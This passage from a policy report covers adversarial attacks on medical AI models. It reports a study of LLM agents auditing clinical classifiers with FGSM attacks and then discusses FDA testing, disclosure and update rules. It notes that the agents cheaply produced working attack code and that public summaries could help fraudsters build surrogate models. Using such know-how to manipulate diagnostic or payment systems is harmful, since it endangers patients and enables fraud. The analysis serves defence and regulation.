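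$$\text{Score} = 100\,(0.35\,s_{\text{FGSM}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{privacy}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{calibration}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{boundary}})$$

Three of the clinical models identified breast cancer from 30 measurements of cells, and three predicted death in intensive care from six vital signs, age and sex. Each agent audited every model three times, for 54 runs. A run counted as fully correct if the total was within five points of the reference answer and each part was within 0.10.

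| Agent | Fully correct runs | Average number of commands | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o stopped five times without filing a report and once filed an empty one. In the remaining failure, it got all four parts right but combined them wrongly, reporting a total of 34.84 when the reference was 56.84. The GPT-4o version, from November 2024, was also the oldest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes to audit all six models, whereas Eniolade estimates that a manual audit takes weeks.

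This is good evidence that capable agents can carry out clear audit instructions cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the audit finds the right problems. The FGSM attack destroyed the simplest breast cancer model's ability to rank patients. The model scored 0.004 out of 1 on that test, yet its total score was still 56.84. A model that failed the attack test completely but got perfect marks on the other three would score 65, enough for a verdict of "conditional" instead of "not recommended".

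The limit on changes to the breast cancer data also mixes units, because it let every measurement change by 0.15 in its own unit. In this data set, the average area of a cell nucleus runs from about 140 to 2,500, while average smoothness runs from about 0.05 to 0.16. The attacker could therefore barely change area but could move smoothness by more than its entire range. In the intensive-care data, the attacker could change each field by 0.05 standard deviations, including the patient's sex.

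Both hardened models scored a perfect 1.0 against FGSM, possibly because their developer had trained them on FGSM examples. Eniolade acknowledges that the surrogate may instead have been too unlike the target to produce a useful attack. A stronger attack that queried the target directly could distinguish a robust model from a failed attack, but the instructions did not include one. Eniolade also designed the scoring scheme, which other researchers have not yet formally reviewed. None of the audited models used deep learning, so the study does not show how well agents would audit an X-ray classifier.

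The most likely use for agents is to repeat a test that people have already designed well, for example each time a developer updates a model. The same skill would help an attacker, because each successful agent wrote working attack code for less than a dollar per run. A fraudster with a surrogate model therefore no longer needs to be a good programmer.

### Compulsory tests and published results

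Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, call for compulsory robustness tests before approval, along with standard benchmarks and certificates. Their main experiment poisoned training data, so it offers little support for testing finished models. There is still a good case for the proposal, because a common test would show hospitals how easily each model breaks under attack. Without that information, hospitals cannot choose sturdier models, and developers gain nothing by building them.

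The drawbacks depend on what happens to a model that does badly. A fixed pass mark, such as 60% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255, would bring back the danger behind the procrastination principle, since developers would train for that perturbation size and might ignore other attacks. Some would use adversarial training, which would make their models less accurate for patients even where no attacker exists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns more generally that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

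A test before approval would also miss products already on the market. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k) clearance, in which a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Testing only new applicants could give the makers of these older devices a cost advantage.

Regulators could require developers to test models against adversarial attacks and report the results, without setting a pass mark. This would avoid many of the problems a pass mark creates. A reviewer could accept a fragile model for sorting a hospital's own scans but reject the same model for automatic payment. However, reviewers would have to use judgement, so similar products might be treated differently.

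Publishing the results would help both buyers and attackers, a conflict that Bortsova and colleagues described. The FDA's draft recommends a public summary that includes the type of model and the size and source of its training data, all of which would help someone build a surrogate. Developers may leave out trade secrets, and the draft does not list performance under attack among the contents it recommends. A developer could add an overall result to the summary and give details of the successful attacks only to the regulator. Even an overall result would show a fraudster which product to try first, though a product that did badly would also have trouble finding customers.

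### Duties that depend on motive and autonomy

Regulators can treat different models differently. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's approach would sort devices by how independently the software acts, from only giving information to acting by itself, and by how much harm could result if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA's paper does not commit the agency to anything, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the basic idea.

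The two scales suit accidental errors. For attacks, Finlayson's question about whether the sender of the data wants a different answer matters as much. The examples below are illustrations, not proposals from the FDA:

| Use | Clinician sees each case | Sender gains from a wrong answer | Proportionate duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a hospital's own X-rays | Yes | Rarely | Ordinary cybersecurity and tests on poor-quality images |
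| Eye screening without a doctor | No | Rarely | The same, with a new photograph when a result looks odd |
| Measuring tumours in a drug trial | Sometimes | Yes | Signed scans and an independent reader |
| Approving payments automatically | No | Yes | An adaptive attack test and random audits |

This approach concentrates spending where attacks are most likely and avoids the accuracy loss that hardening can bring for most diagnostic models. Its main difficulty is that the motive to attack a model can change with how the model is used. A developer could get approval for software that sorts a hospital's scans and later sell it to an insurer. The duty would have to fall on whoever uses the model for the new purpose, and in the United States that may be a company the FDA does not regulate.

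Two other ideas in the discussion paper are poorly suited to dealing with attacks. The first is to assess generative AI somewhat as examiners assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from realistic clinical conditions, because nobody can test every possible input. This would show how the software handles typical patients. But a model that passes may still change its diagnosis when a pixel gets slightly brighter, which a doctor would not do. An attacker can use the model's gradient to find an input that causes an error, without testing every input.

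The second idea, described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal that a model is getting worse as patients or scanners change. A successful attack on a payer looks like an ordinary approval, so monitoring would miss it unless auditors also checked random cases against the original data.

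### Sealed data and incident reports

Requiring scanners to digitally sign their images would not reduce diagnostic accuracy, and regulators would not have to predict the next attack. But no single American agency controls every step from the scanner to the insurer. The FDA could ask manufacturers to build signing into new scanners, but it could not make insurers check the signatures. CMS could refuse to pay for certain procedures without a signed image, but only some years later, once clinics had replaced their older scanners.

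Incident reporting would cost less. Device manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. An altered photograph that secures payment for a harmless procedure may fit none of these categories, and insurers usually have no such duty for their claims software. A reporting rule for attacks would need to cover payers and count only confirmed alterations, because false alarms from detectors would otherwise far outnumber real cases. There might be very few reports, but each would include the original and altered files, which researchers have never had from a real clinical case.

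Companies would hesitate to report incidents that embarrass them or invite imitation. Reporting confidentially to a trusted body that publishes only totals would ease that concern.

It is unclear whether the FDA could impose much of this under current law. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the FDA identify the changes to its powers that it needs to oversee AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has since told the FDA to assess whether it has enough authority to monitor these devices after sale. Some consider its existing powers adequate.

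### Updates agreed in advance

A developer who discovers a new attack may want to retrain the model quickly. But the FDA's system assumes that a device stays largely the same after approval, and a significant change usually needs a new application. Since 2022 the law has let developers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the developer will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan then need no new application, provided that the device remains safe and effective.

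*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 sets out what a plan must contain, how the agency reviews it and which changes still need a new application. The guidance is advisory, but the legal basis for the plans is binding.

A plan for adversarial attacks could work like this:

1. The developer reserves a set of patient data that it never uses for training.
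2. When someone finds a new attack, the developer adds examples of it to the training data and retrains the model.
3. An evaluator attacks the new version with the old attacks, the new one and others that the developer has not seen.
4. The developer releases the update only if it finds at least as many diseased patients as the plan requires, overall and in each main group, and resists the attacks better than before.
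5. The developer tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the previous version available in case the new one causes problems.

Such a plan partly addresses the worry that weaknesses in hospital software go unfixed for years. It removes the wait for the regulator, though hospitals still have to install and check the update. Frequent retraining would also make an attacker's surrogate model outdated sooner, at least where the retrained model relies on different patterns.

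If the accuracy limit in the fourth step allows each update to find one percentage point fewer cancers than the version before it, five updates could together lose five points without breaking the plan. The FDA could prevent this by measuring every update against the version it originally authorised. It could also require a new application when the training data, the patients or the purpose changes, because a plan written for a hospital's radiology department gives no assurance about how the model would perform in an insurer's payment system.
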